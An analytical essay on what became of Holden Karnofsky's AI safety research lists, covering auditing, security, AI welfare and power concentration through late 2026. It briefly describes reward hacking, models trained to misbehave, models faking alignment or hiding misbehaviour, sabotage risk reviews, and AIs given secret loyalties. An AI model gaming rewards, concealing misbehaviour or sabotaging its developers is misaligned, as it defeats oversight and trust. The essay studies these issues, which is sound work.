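A few people took up questions from Karnofsky's list. On 27 February 2022 somebody posted an answer to the question of how to value long-run outcomes, with Karnofsky's name in the title. In May another reader began a series on whether interpretability research, which tries to find out what happens inside an AI model, is the kind of well-scoped work Karnofsky was looking for. The reader presented the series as an answer to one of his questions, but had said in advance that it wouldn't examine other kinds of research in much depth, so it could answer only part of the question. Both writers clearly had the list in mind, though they might have written something similar without it.

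Forty posts and comments on two forums link to the questions, though a few are counted twice because they appeared on both. Of the forty, 24 date from 2022, nine from 2023, five from 2024 and one from 2025. The remaining one is the directory, which first appeared in 2020 and gained the link later. The forty include Hobbhahn and colleagues' six stories, Karnofsky's own essay on nearcasting and, more surprisingly, work on intermediate goals for reducing nuclear risk.

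Caleb Parikh, who was thinking about grant programmes for this kind of research, asked anyone who had started working on a question because of the post to get in touch. Parikh had so far met many people who were "supportive of others trying" but few who had put substantial effort into such questions.

Karnofsky suggested that readers test themselves in stages, from picturing a day's work on a question to spending about 60 focused hours on it over four weeks, and he expected most to stop before the four weeks began. A list can still be useful even if most readers drop out. If 500 people start and a third of them pass each of four stages, about six are left (500 ÷ 81). Six would have been a large addition to the fewer than 20 people he counted in the field, and a grantmaker could easily have met none of them.

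### From a shortage of projects to 39 of them

In 2022 Karnofsky complained of a shortage of well-scoped alignment research. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said there was now plenty of it and listed 39 projects he wanted to see. He recalled ending an earlier series of blog posts with a "call to vigilance" because he had no actions to recommend.

He had also left Open Philanthropy. He spent some time at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, then joined Anthropic about six months before the interview. He advises the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, which includes revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, working out which threats matter most and helping to plan its security. He said he gave up little independence by joining, because he is married to Anthropic's president and nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked.

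He attributed the new abundance mainly to better AI. Alignment researchers used to have no systems capable enough to be interesting, so they theorised. Now they can train a "model organism", an AI model they deliberately teach to misbehave, and try out ways of correcting it. They can also work on faults that nobody trained in on purpose, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by writing the expected answers into a program that should calculate them. Researchers found that it helps somewhat to tell the model that reward hacking is fine during training, and to tell it the opposite in real use. The training then rewards the model for following instructions rather than defying them.

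If Karnofsky is right, the experiments became possible because companies built more capable models for their own purposes, and the lists did little to end the shortage. Karnofsky had funded alignment research without expecting much from it, but by 2025 he wanted to "shovel money into it".

The two statements also use different standards. In 2022 he wanted work that was easy to join and addressed the hardest part of the problem. In 2025 he mostly praised work with a clear task, a supportive employer and an obvious result. A project can have all of these and still miss the hard part. He acknowledged this risk in work on reward hacking, where a researcher who seems to have reduced the behavior may only have taught the model to hide it better. He thought today's models were unreliable enough that researchers could put some upper limit on how much they were missing. That is a reason to do the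 experiments now, but it also means they will become less informative as models improve.

Open Philanthropy's spending followed a similar course. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The areas included interpretability, safeguards that still work when a model tries to get around them, and models that only pretend to be aligned. This is close to what Karnofsky meant in 2022 when he said that identifying suitable research would make more funding available. But his list may not have been the cause, because he had helped to run Open Philanthropy and the opportunities had improved for everybody. The call left out coups and AI rights, but it covered only technical research, so Open Philanthropy may still have been willing to fund work on them.

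### Four topics since 2022

The table follows four topics from the lists to late 2026.

| Topic | Place on Karnofsky's lists | Earlier source | First dedicated people | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and monitoring | In the 2023 playbook | Hobbhahn and colleagues' stories, 2022, which include auditing firms | A small group designing company policies in 2023 | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December |
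| Information security | In the 2022 appendix and the playbook | A post on careers in security | Extra staff for Anthropic's security team after September 2023 | Protection against the most capable states is still out of reach |
| Concentrated power and AI welfare | Coups and AI rights in the 2022 appendix, neither in the playbook | Philosophical work on digital minds | A full-time welfare post at Anthropic by July 2025 | 43 of 59 people surveyed at a leaders' meeting wanted more resources for preventing power grabs |
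| A realistic best case | In the 2022 questions | Writing on a "long reflection" | Fewer than ten people in 2022, by Karnofsky's guess | A few partial answers |

### Standards, and who carried them out

Standards and monitoring look like the greatest success of *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Karnofsky imagined voluntary rules leading to a profession of auditors, whose methods governments would then copy. But he also warned that the playbook's content wasn't new, and credited conversations with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and with Carl Shulman.

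Karnofsky also helped carry out the idea. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2023 he, Christiano and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were looking for commitments that companies might actually adopt. They helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and most leading companies now have something similar. Karnofsky would presumably have done this work even if he had never published the playbook, so the list is better evidence of his intentions than of its effect on readers.

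Many outsiders also took the policies as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did, which Karnofsky says he never intended. He says METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead with equally capable and unprotected models, as long as it was open about doing so. He had wanted the policies to push companies to prepare and to give regulators a prototype. By 2025 he thought some companies had made commitments they would not keep, and that revising them had become far more painful than he or METR had expected.

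Outside reviews came later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was released together with the report it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's report, which had Karnofsky as one of its four authors, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

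In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. This suggests that an outside reviewer could get a company to correct its argument.

The October review was less reassuring about the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models in July was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from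 Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take more on trust.

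The American government then set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December 2026, quotes the White House on what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do. By 31 December, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. None of this is law, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the underlying accord nonbinding.

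Company policies came first, then outside reviewers, then officials asking for auditors, an order that fits the playbook rather well. But the timing is better explained by a wave of incidents involving misaligned AI and an apparent acceleration in AI progress, both of which Cotra (2026) described in September 2026 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. These developments had convinced a number of researchers and company leaders that the danger was urgent, and had led to a lot of discussion about outside evaluators. Karnofsky had also told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the political climate was not very hospitable, and that if it changed, the reasons might well have little to do with the policy work people were doing then.

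The earlier work may still have influenced what governments asked for. By the time officials wanted companies to act, METR had already reviewed risk reports and several companies had given outsiders access. Karnofsky said in 2025 that most of the regulation then expected borrowed heavily from the companies' policies. He helped develop those policies, so an account from the officials who drafted the accord would be more convincing.

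Cotra worried that talk of auditing was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies don't yet make claims that an auditor can cleanly verify. The playbook had also conceded that a company could choose a lenient auditor, and the six companies will be hiring their own auditors.

### Security, and what companies would have bought anyway

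The most specific account of cause and effect concerns information security. 80,000 Hours' summary of its July 2023 interview with Karnofsky called the subject important and underrated, and the playbook likewise said it got little emphasis. In 2025 Karnofsky recounted, from a public statement by Anthropic, that after the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its security team said it could not meet the new requirements without more people, and was given them.

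That is evidence that the policy led Anthropic to add security staff, and Karnofsky, who had long been convinced that security mattered, helped develop the idea behind the policy. But Anthropic already had a security team, and any company with valuable secrets has reason to expand one. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* mentions people who doubted that security belonged on such a list because the major companies could simply hire security professionals who had no interest in existential risk, a view Karnofsky disagreed with.

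Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of suffering a theft that would cost it $1 billion. It should be willing to pay up to $100 million to prevent the theft. If the theft would also cost the rest of the world $100 billion, preventing it is worth $10.1 billion, but a company that considers only its own losses will still spend no more than $100 million. Commercial interest could therefore explain much of the security work that companies do, even if most of the worthwhile spending never happens. People who list security as a safety priority can take credit only for spending beyond what the company would have spent to protect itself.

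Observers can't easily tell where that line is. One of Karnofsky's examples was Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy out a very large file such as a model's weights. These limits protect both the public and the company's investment. Hiring more staff to meet a published safety requirement is somewhat better evidence, because the company had to do more than it was already doing.

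Karnofsky's view of the task had changed too. By 2025 he increasingly thought preventing sabotage might matter more than preventing theft. Someone inside a company, or one of its AIs, might give a new model a secret loyalty or a hidden way to control it. He also thought some policies had overemphasized the risk of a lone terrorist stealing a model, since anyone able to steal and run one would probably have an easier way to do harm. A security engineer who had followed the playbook exactly might have spent two years on the less important part of the problem, although many of the same skills apply to both.

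### Two topics that grew without the playbook

More people began working on concentrated power and AI welfare even though the playbook had left both topics out. In July 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had one person working full-time on the welfare of its models and was trying to hire another. Their possible projects included checking whether a model expresses the same preferences when asked in different ways and giving a model the option to end a conversation.

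Two years after writing the playbook, Karnofsky was working on a plan for reducing the risk that people use AI to seize power, one of the subjects he had deliberately left out of the playbook. He hoped to persuade Anthropic to adopt the plan and to include the subject in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

He also argued for work on welfare by connecting it to misalignment. He suggested that a power-seeking AI could win human allies by pointing to how badly people treated it, and that treating AIs reasonably well would remove this grievance. If so, welfare arguably belonged on a list about misalignment from the beginning.

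MacAskill's menu came out in October 2025, too late to have caused either development at Anthropic. Finnveden's list and Bowman's checklist, both from 2024, came early enough to have contributed, and Bowman worked there. But working every day with systems that talk as if they had preferences also gives people at an AI company a more immediate reason to think about AI welfare. Without an account from whoever created the post, better chatbots and better lists are about equally good explanations for it.

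### The question that few people answered

Karnofsky's question about a realistic best case has had only partial answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues' stories end too early to answer it, and Carlsmith's waystations are meant to make a full description of success unnecessary for now. *AI 2040* is probably the closest, but it concentrates on getting through the dangerous period, and Karnofsky asked what comes after it.

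Companies have made more progress on a smaller version of the question. By 2025 OpenAI had published a "model spec", which describes how its AI should behave when instructions or values conflict, and Karnofsky hoped other companies would follow. Such a document might determine whether an AI helps a user who is plotting a coup, but not how a society with billions of digital people should hold an election.

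The same author put security and the best-case question on the same list with comparable enthusiasm, but only security became an occupation. This suggests that being listed matters less than whether anyone will pay for the work and whether the people doing it can tell when they have succeeded. A company needs someone to guard its models today, but it can put off deciding what the world should look like after superintelligence. Even if an essay on that subject is excellent, nobody may be able to prove it. The best-case question may also be harder, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of lack of demand.

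### Did the omissions delay anything?

The case that the lists and their gaps changed later priorities starts with Karnofsky's influence as a funder. A constitutional lawyer worried about coups who looked to the playbook for work would have found nothing that quite suited them. Training also takes time, so a topic that people overlooked in 2023 may still lack experienced staff long after they notice it, as MacAskill found with many of his newer areas.

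A list's omissions can also carry over into company policy. The company policies of 2023 grew out of the same conversations as the playbook, and as late as October 2025 Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly to address dangerous misuse by people. Karnofsky hoped to add power grabs to it, which suggests that the company had no adequate plan for them. But there is no evidence that the playbook caused this gap. Policies that depend on tests of what a model can do suit weapons well but coups poorly, because coups depend more on who controls the model.

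The opposing argument is that other people soon filled the gaps. Finnveden's list, which covered digital minds, appeared about seven months after the playbook. Bowman's checklist included AI welfare later that year, and Anthropic had a full-time post on the subject by the following summer. The most conspicuous gap in MacAskill's menu was checking whether companies keep their promises, and about fourteen months later the White House was setting dates for auditors.

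The harm from omitting a topic depends on how quickly somebody else would raise it. If the chance of that is 80 percent each year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 years. At 20 percent, it is five years, which could be longer than the whole transition to transformative AI. The chance is probably closer to 80 percent for topics that are easy to explain or that a company runs into during its ordinary work.

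The argument that others would have filled the gaps seems stronger for the playbook. Its author had written about coups and AI rights the year before, other lists were available, and people began working on both subjects within about two years. But one full-time post is a small response to the possible mistreatment of an enormous population, and there might have been several if the lists had given AI rights a more prominent place.

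These examples probably make omissions look less harmful than they are. People can trace what happened to an omitted topic only after somebody notices it, so topics that were picked up quickly are overrepresented. If five of twenty omitted topics attract attention within two years and nobody notices the other fifteen, a historian who studies the known cases will find that every one of them attracted attention within two years.
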